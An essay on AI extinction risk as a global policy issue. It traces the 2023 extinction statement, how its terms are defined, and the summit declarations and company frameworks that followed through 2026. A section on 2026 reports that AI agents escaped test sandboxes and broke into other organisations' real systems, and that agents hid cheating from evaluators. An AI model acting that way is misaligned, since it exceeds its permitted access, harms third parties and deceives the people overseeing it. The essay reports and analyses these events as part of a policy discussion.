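# Extinction Risk from AI as a Shared Global Priority, and Who Writes the Rules

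## The 2023 statement and the terms of the debate

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The worry predates the technology. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the prospect of people losing control of machines in a piece published only after his death. For decades, mainly novelists, philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed the risk. It reached governments in 2023, when the heads of three leading AI companies joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in calling it a global priority. Officials and companies have since used this language in declarations and rules. Critics say the language draws attention away from the harm AI does now, benefits the companies giving the warning and neglects the interests of countries outside the West.

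### One sentence and its signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He also recalled that for most of his time in the field his colleagues had treated human extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their careers if they raised it.

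More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by the day of publication, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, headed the list. They were followed by the chief executives Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were competing to build the systems in question. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders. The fuller list on a saved copy of the statement includes a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a former UN disarmament chief, an infectious-disease specialist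 from Stanford and a former prime minister of Nepal.

The organisers emphasised how international the signatories were. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil. But these people signed as individuals. A Tsinghua University professor's signature shows that some serious people in Beijing share the worry, but it is very little evidence of what the Chinese government will do.

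On the statement's page, the organisers said they wanted to "open up discussion" of the gravest risks, which people found hard to voice. They also wanted to create common knowledge, so that anyone worried about those risks would know how many prominent people shared the worry, and would know that others knew it too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

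Two months before the statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had gathered over 1,000 signatures for a letter demanding a six-month pause in building the largest models. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, and Altman complained that it lacked technical nuance. The new statement was deliberately short because Hendrycks wanted experts who disagreed about remedies to be able to sign it, and he thought a long list of interventions would dilute the message. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it named no particular dangers, no remedies and nobody responsible for acting. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, interpreted this vagueness less favorably, as allowing company heads to sign without giving up any of their future options.

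It also let people sign while meaning different things. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days after publication, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought AI deserved at least as much effort as governments put into future pandemics. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. One case among several hundred proves little about the rest, but it means the signature count is only an upper limit on how many signatories believed in the danger as worded.

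Hendrycks explained the choice of comparisons in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He chose pandemics to stress preparation, because the public had ignored them before COVID-19 and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard in the same way. He chose nuclear war to stress cooperation, because states had worked together to reduce that danger and he wanted the same level of effort on AI. Readers who commented on the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, wondered why it left out climate change. One guessed that including it would provoke attacks from both sides of American politics. Another guessed that AI was closer to weapons and disease, because fewer actors are involved and the damage could come abruptly. The omission matters for diplomacy because climate talks have long centred on what rich countries owe poor ones, whereas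 the main nuclear treaty gives special standing to a few states that already had the weapons.

### What the terms mean

Writers on AI risk use several terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a drug company connects an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to an automated laboratory, and the agent makes a new virus. If the virus kills everyone, that is extinction. If it kills most people and the survivors never rebuild anything like a civilisation, the disaster is existential but not an extinction. If it kills a million people and the world recovers, the disaster is a catastrophe.

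These words describe the size of the disaster and leave its cause open. If a director of the company ordered the virus, the agent did as it was told and nobody lost control. If the agent made the virus against instructions and the staff could not stop it, they lost control, even if the virus turned out to be harmless. If the company also uses AI to pick volunteers for its drug trials, and the software keeps rejecting women for no good reason, that is a present harm whether or not there is a virus.

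The literature does not define these terms consistently. The usual source for existential risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 definition appears in the review *Extinction of the human species*. It covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Under this definition, extinction risk is one part of existential risk. Yet Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report that follows from a 2022 US law, use "existential risk" for human extinction alone, and "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Catastrophic risk has no single agreed threshold. Lawmakers who use the term usually set a number of casualties or an amount of damage, which can be far below what would end civilisation.

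Journalists blur the terms as well. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that most people could die. Semafor's headline was *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The death of most people would be a catastrophe, and an existential one if humanity never recovered, but it would not be extinction. Readers who want to know what a government or a scientist has agreed to need to check which of these terms they used.

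Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments commissioned in 2023, currently requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI require only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that sometimes resisted a shutdown command could meet the European definition without meeting the report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no common definition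 that people could widely act on. California's legislators nonetheless made loss of control one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. A model that led the field in 2023 is ordinary now, so rules for "frontier" developers cover different models each year unless they set a fixed technical threshold.

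Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, fraud and exploitative labour. They overlap with the risks of frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images both as risks of the most capable systems and as well-documented harms whose prevalence nobody has measured systematically.

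### How AI might kill everyone

People who take the danger seriously describe three main routes, of which only loss of control is peculiar to AI. Krueger told the Canadian committee that companies are trying to build systems much smarter than people at everything, yet engineers do not understand even existing systems, because training produces them and nobody designs their inner workings. He added that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that developers can give a system goals only approximately. A small error in those goals, he argued, might lead a superintelligent system to take resources that people need to survive and use them for its own purposes. The argument fails if systems never become that capable, or if developers learn to set goals precisely enough. Expert views on the likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety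 Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

On the other two routes, people may stay in charge throughout. Someone might use AI to engineer a pandemic. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks listed bioweapons deadlier than natural diseases among the dangers. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The other route is war, in which rival states hand weapons and decisions to AI for fear of falling behind, and a crisis escalates faster than leaders can stop it. Researchers at RAND concluded in 2025 that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, since deterrence and the habit of managing crises still hold leaders back. It is easier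 to show that AI could cause a catastrophe than that it could cause extinction, because even a terrible war or plague would probably leave survivors. For this reason, a RAND scientist argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be harder than is commonly assumed.

### Why the choice of words can matter

A framing presents an issue so that one definition of the problem, and the remedies that fit it, stand out, even if the facts stay the same. If officials treat a model that writes fluent text in most languages as a labour question, they will consult unions and employment ministries and discuss pay, retraining and liability. If they treat the same model as a possible threat to human survival, they will consult security agencies, weapons specialists and the few engineers who know how the largest models work, and discuss licences, inspections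 and limits on who may build such models.

Public bodies also have limited staff, so attention to one danger can mean less attention to another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that regulators who overestimate the chance of AI slipping out of control may neglect harms that are more immediate and easier to measure. But a regulator that devotes all its resources to measurable harms will be unprepared for one that has not happened yet.

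In an early example of a framing and a remedy arriving together, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI about a week before the statement, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. But not everything that followed the statement can be credited to it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden that month to discuss regulation. On the day the statement was published, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) observed in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the British prime minister's office had invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. To show that a framing changed a policy, one has to find a choice that officials would otherwise have made differently, not just matching vocabulary.

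### Three meanings of "shared global priority"

The signatories wrote that reducing extinction risk *should be* a global priority. Whether states share that priority depends on which of three senses of "share" is meant.

States may share the belief that the danger is real. They may also give it the same weight against their other needs, such as electricity, jobs or defence. Or they may accept common rules, such as limits on development, duties to report accidents, and inspections by outsiders.

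Believing in the danger, making it a priority and agreeing to rules do not guarantee one another. A government can believe that AI might kill everyone and still put the electricity grid first. Two governments can rank the danger equally high and still refuse each other's inspectors because each thinks the technology is so important. A state that doesn't much believe in the danger can accept rules to keep access to a large market or to restrain a rival. The 2023 statement expresses belief in the danger and ranks it with the word "alongside", but contains nothing about rules. Schneier accepted the ranking but not the belief.

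The forewords to the 2026 safety report show the difference. Bengio stresses a shared understanding of risks at the frontier. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, agrees that safety is critical, and says that for India and the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) it is tied to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues give uneven AI use as a reason why rankings might diverge. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

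Each sense also needs its own evidence. A signed declaration is weak evidence of shared belief, since signing requires little sacrifice. Rankings show in budgets and in how ministers spend their time. Common rules exist when a text imposes duties and somebody can check whether states or companies meet them.

### Where the rules are discussed

Governments and companies argue about AI rules mainly in five places:

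- The AI summits are meetings of governments, companies and researchers that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and, in 2026, India.
- The G7 is a club of seven rich democracies, which negotiate common positions with the European Union at the table.
- The United Nations gives every member state a seat, and now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
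- National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their remits differ: South Korea's includes loss of control, while the American one concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- The companies write their own safety frameworks, which 12 of them published or updated in 2025, and most of what they promise there remains voluntary.

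## How governments and AI companies took up the language

Politicians began quoting the extinction statement within months of its publication. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech in late October, a few days before he hosted the first AI summit. When governments negotiated joint texts, they instead wrote of harm that could be "catastrophic", risks that are "severe" or "serious", and loss of human control over AI.

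| Text and date | Issued by | Strongest wording on risk | "Extinction" or "existential"? | Signatories | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments at the UK summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Neither | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks, study them together and make policy country by country |
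| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | Governments at the South Korean and British summit | "severe risks" | Neither | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers), without China | To work out risk thresholds with companies and link up safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Companies at the Seoul summit | "severe risks" that become "intolerable" | Neither | 16 companies | To set thresholds, publish safety frameworks and hold back models that exceed the thresholds |
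| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Governments at the French and Indian summit | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Neither | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and UK | To widen access to AI and continue work on transparency |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Governments at the Indian summit | No named danger; a heading on secure and trusted AI | Neither | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | To support voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and skills |
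| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | "serious risks to safety and security" | Neither, and no "catastrophic" | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Little of their own; they ask for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and study of an international institution |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, 9 November 2026 | France | "loss of control" | Neither in the commitment on evaluating risk | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups | To evaluate models in a common way, report serious incidents and be able to shut systems down |

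These texts seldom combine grave language with firm commitments. The governments at Bletchley used the gravest word of the series but promised little beyond further study. The Call for Control asked for an institution that could verify what states and companies do, though it described the danger with a milder word.

### "Catastrophic" at Bletchley, "severe" in Seoul

At Bletchley the governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the risks they recognised, from easier cyberattacks and biological weapons to the difficulty of keeping control of increasingly autonomous systems. The governments also mentioned bias, privacy and disinformation.

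Since "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, a minister who feared extinction and a minister who feared a cyberattack on hospitals could agree to the same sentence. That probably helped the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria to sign one text. In exchange, the governments gave up ranking AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 extinction statement had done, and none of them agreed at Bletchley to give AI any particular weight against its other needs. They stated a shared belief in loose terms and left each country to set its own rules.

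Six months later in Seoul, ministers described the danger by what a model could do instead of by the size of the disaster. They wrote that risks would be "severe" if a model could meaningfully help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Testers can look for these abilities before anyone is harmed, which they cannot do with "extinction" or "catastrophe". But the new wording doesn't describe how bad the outcome might be, and a reader of the Seoul texts would not learn that several of the scientists advising these governments feared AI could kill everyone. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

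Sixteen companies made a parallel set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below that point. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. No other text in the table contains a promise not to build something. The weakness of this promise is that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it.

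The leaders in Seoul also issued a statement on the science of AI safety. In it, they commend the new AI safety institutes and plan to use shared assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, to align their policies "where appropriate". The institutes later formed an international network, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

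### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was an "AI Action Summit". According to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), its 799-word final statement concentrated on economic opportunity and did almost nothing to make the technology safer. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce 109 billion euros of investment in AI. In the final statement, which Digital Watch reproduces as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, governments praise the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but do not ask whether the companies kept them. Campos and Touzet (2025) criticised this lack of follow-up in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. In their paragraph on safety, the governments promised to keep addressing only one danger, the risk to "information integrity", meaning the reliability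 of the information people receive.

People who worried about extinction took this as a retreat. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft before the summit, contrasted the text with company heads' forecasts. Amodei had said the month before that he expected human-level AI by 2027, and Hassabis thought it was three to five years away. The article also quotes Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, complaining that the draft said "absolutely nothing about the global security risks posed by superintelligent AI systems".

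Others gained from the change. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the passage on information integrity, a subject it had found entirely absent from the 2024 declaration. It also complained that governments had stopped short of concrete measures, so this present harm got no firmer treatment than the catastrophic harm it replaced. Business Standard's *AI Action Summit in Paris calls for human-centric approach towards AI use* (2025) reports that the signatories also called for urgent action on inequality and for help for developing countries to build their capacity. In covering this broader range of concerns, the signatories said nothing about the most capable models.

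Milder wording did not win over everyone. The US and the UK stayed out, while China and India signed, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. US Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation". A British government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" and lacked practical clarity on global governance. A small change in wording could not have satisfied both governments, since the UK stayed out at least partly because the text said too little about danger, and the US seemed to fear rules of almost any kind.

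The US, the UK and China all signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It focused on access to AI, skills, science and economic growth, under a Sanskrit motto about the welfare and happiness of all. The signatories backed voluntary schemes, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy systems. They described security as something to understand better and did not name any catastrophe. Signing therefore revealed very little about whether a government believed AI could kill large numbers of people. But the signatories did endorse a claim that many poorer countries care about more, that being left without AI is itself a harm.

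### What the companies wrote down

AI companies also moved away from the word "extinction" in their documents, although the chief executives of three leading companies had signed the 2023 statement. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people, including existential risk. The revised framework of April 2025 used "severe harm" as its central term, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition did not mention existential risk.

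Companies have a practical reason for such a change. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous pathogen and then decide whether to release the model, but it has no test that measures the probability of extinction. Still, people who read only the framework will see a company preparing for something like a very bad industrial accident, even though its chief executive signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

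Securities filings are even further from the language of 2023. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement. In its annual report for 2024, Microsoft told investors that poor development or use of AI could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society". It listed this among the things that might make customers less willing to accept its products, and it did not mention extinction. Lawyers write such passages to warn shareholders of financial risks, with lawsuits in mind, so the omission is poor evidence of what Microsoft's managers believe. It does show that the company did not feel obliged to disclose the extinction warning. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time and published no such reports.

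Warnings that AI threatened humanity also largely faded from the headlines after the Trump administration took office and countries including Canada turned to the technology's economic benefits, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. This time the statement proposed a remedy, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it.

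### The incidents and warnings of 2026

The gravest language about AI returned between May and September 2026, because AI agents broke into real computer systems and employees of the companies that build them spoke publicly about the end of humanity.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, lists the main incidents:

- In May, OpenAI agents took part in an incident at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language.
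- In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test models, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.
- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

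Whether these incidents count as "loss of control" depends on the definition. The agents did things their developers had not wanted, and people failed to stop them for some days. That may be enough under the looser European definition, but it falls well short of the one in the International AI Safety Report. The incidents are good evidence that tests can fail to contain capable agents, but only indirect evidence about extinction, since many further steps separate a break-in at a software company from the death of everyone. They also weakened the argument that such behaviour occurs only in laboratory experiments and fiction.

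Staff at the companies had already begun to organise. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a joint statement by employees of rival laboratories. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would let the world "pace" development, and they singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. The statement still used the language of loss of control, and was fairly cautious.

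The language became much blunter in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the two firms were "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its methods for keeping models to their intended goals. Sputnik is a weak source and gives Coxon's name as Jacob Steinhardt, so its account of Hubinger's figure deserves some caution. Within days Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

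Unlike the official texts, the staff warnings include a date and a number, which make them easier to remember and easier to attack. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told a conference in Montreal that a figure such as 10% was "not a mathematical result" but a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public when speakers present it as a measurement. He has a point about the number, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Hubinger's figure, if Sputnik reported it correctly, is a considered opinion. It is still informative because his job is to look for failures in these models, and Gomez's objection to false precision does not show that the danger is small. Coxon's sentence is limited in a different way, because he was reporting what his colleagues believe and most of them have not spoken for themselves.

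Ministers welcomed the debate but avoided repeating the word. At the same conference, a questioner asked Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He answered, "We take all the risks seriously." Less than a week later, his prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the Call for Control.

### The United Nations in September 2026

On 16 September, six days before world leaders gathered in New York, UN secretary-general António Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spent nearly half of his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), and said that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries took part. His wording had hardened since the previous year, when he told the Security Council that AI posed "grave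 risks" if left unregulated, as Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) reports.

Guterres's list changes what "existential" means by including deepening inequality, which causes great suffering but which hardly anyone expects to kill all humans. Rafizadeh's *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'* tries to fit all three items to one definition, risks that could permanently halt humanity's progress, which is close to the philosophers' sense. But its discussion of AI includes the worry that most developing countries will depend on foreign computing power and models, which is a question of who holds power over whom. Guterres's list is less precise, but governments in Africa or the Pacific would recognise some of their own concerns in it. It also includes climate change, which Hendrycks's 2023 comparison had left out. Sputnik's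 headline changed Guterres's "runaway" AI to "control-loss".

Five days later the leaders of Finland and Norway published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It says that rapid development "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". The signatories were responding to recent cases of capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They do not name the companies or the incidents, but the description fits the cases at Hugging Face. Two of the companies concerned were due to address the Security Council that week.

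The leaders who signed the Call note warnings from scientists and executives that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but they neither endorse nor dispute the worst of those warnings. They emphasise "control" instead, using the word in the title and again in the demand that AI "remain under human direction, oversight and control". The word is useful to governments because it describes a condition they can require now. A leader who thinks extinction far-fetched can still insist that a company be able to stop its own software. But the word does not specify what happens if control fails, so a reader cannot tell whether the signatories think the stakes are a data breach or the end of civilisation.

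Those modest words accompanied the most ambitious requests in any of the texts. The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together once models passed certain capability levels. The word "explore" leaves every signatory free to conclude that no such institution is needed.

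The appeal also had an unusual mix of signatories: eight EU member states, the president of the European Commission, Australia, Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They said they wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a clause that could have come from New Delhi. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the original signatories. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported the appeal alongside President Trump's speech to the General Assembly, in which he rejected any global scheme to control AI.

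The timing suggests that the staff warnings may have prompted the appeal, as does a remark by Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, who signed it. In The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, he says that quite a number of states were now concerned "in terms of what we're reading in the last number of weeks". But leaders had been reading about the break-ins as well as about extinction, and the Call cites the break-ins more directly. Nobody outside those governments can separate the two influences on this evidence.

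On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened a meeting on AI and international security. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In September 2025 a scientific briefer listed loss of human control among the risks, according to the UN's summary of the debate. But Stanciuc notes that the 2026 meeting was the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four people briefed the ambassadors: Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Delangue's company had been the target of the July break-in, and Altman's company had built the agents involved.

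Bengio went furthest, telling the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the behaviour. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three major threats as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, international agreements on AI that is safe by design, and licensing of frontier AI. He also told the Council that the race between companies was "the product of choices", and that companies that said they would slow down if they could were able to do so.

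Speaking by video, Amodei said that AI, "if managed poorly", could even be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). "A risk to humanity as a whole" is broader and vaguer than the phrase he signed in 2023. It could mean extinction, a collapse from which people never recover, or a temporary disaster that reaches every country. "If managed poorly" also leaves room for the benefits he went on to describe, including a newly discovered molecular machine that might be useful in gene therapy. He described two dangers, AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he calls for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting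 of serious incidents. By 2026 he was therefore proposing remedies, which the 2023 statement had deliberately left out.

Altman told the Council that he wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. Three years earlier he had signed the sentence that did most to bring that belief before governments. His practical demands had since grown stricter. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports his warning that humans could lose control of the future to AI. This is closer to what philosophers call existential risk than to extinction, since people might survive but no longer decide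 anything.

The governments answered in milder terms. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that preventing potentially catastrophic consequences could not be left to companies alone. The United States opposed a global regulator, and China asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not have to decide how far it agreed with the warnings.

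### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, less than two years after his AI Action Summit, Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and online. In 2025 he had presented AI mainly as an investment, but now he wrote of "real risks" to "our collective security" in a post that NDTV reproduced in *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The meeting's declaration credits earlier work, including the Seoul company commitments, a G7 meeting at Évian, the Security Council session and the Call for Control, but not Macron's 2025 summit or the summits in New Delhi and Bletchley.

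The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) officially lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All but France had signed the Call for Control. Seven weeks earlier, 20 countries had asked for controls in general terms, but far fewer signed the Paris text, which involved companies and included specific commitments. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's organisation.

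ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US treasury secretary, but none of their governments is on the official list of endorsers of 9 November, which remains open. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, contrary to that list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the larger absentees are the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta.

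The Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework also covers risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This wording turns a fear about the future of humanity into an engineering task. That explains part of its appeal, because a government or company can accept it without any view on whether the risk ends in extinction. Gomez had objected in September to anyone putting a number on extinction, and in November his company signed a text that treats loss of control as a risk to evaluate. But the text omits the reason for urgency, and someone who knew only this text might wonder why loss of control needed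 a summit of heads of government.

The declaration's commitments are more detailed than those in any earlier text. Developers promise to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to have ways of shutting them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. All sides are to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a shared public collection. Lawyers quickly attacked the declaration for not being binding.

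The Paris Call, though, is weaker than the Call for Control on the points that would give outsiders power. The September leaders had wanted mandatory testing before release. In November developers agreed to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so a company under a lenient government is held to lenient standards. The proposed international institution became a plan to study a mechanism for cooperation. The official version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, beside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the official copy from Carney's office omits the word.

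## The case that extinction is a danger all countries share

The Paris Call does not explain why a fault in one company's software should worry every government, but scientists and campaigners have tried to. They argue that the harm would cross borders, that no state could contain it alone, and that every state would lose more from it than it could gain by winning the race to build the most capable systems.

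In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio told the ambassadors that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone, and that does not respect the borders we defend", and he called the competition between AI companies "a race where everyone loses". He described a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago who both want AI to improve their children's lives, and said that people's hopes and concerns were the same in every nation. At the same meeting, Amodei said that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

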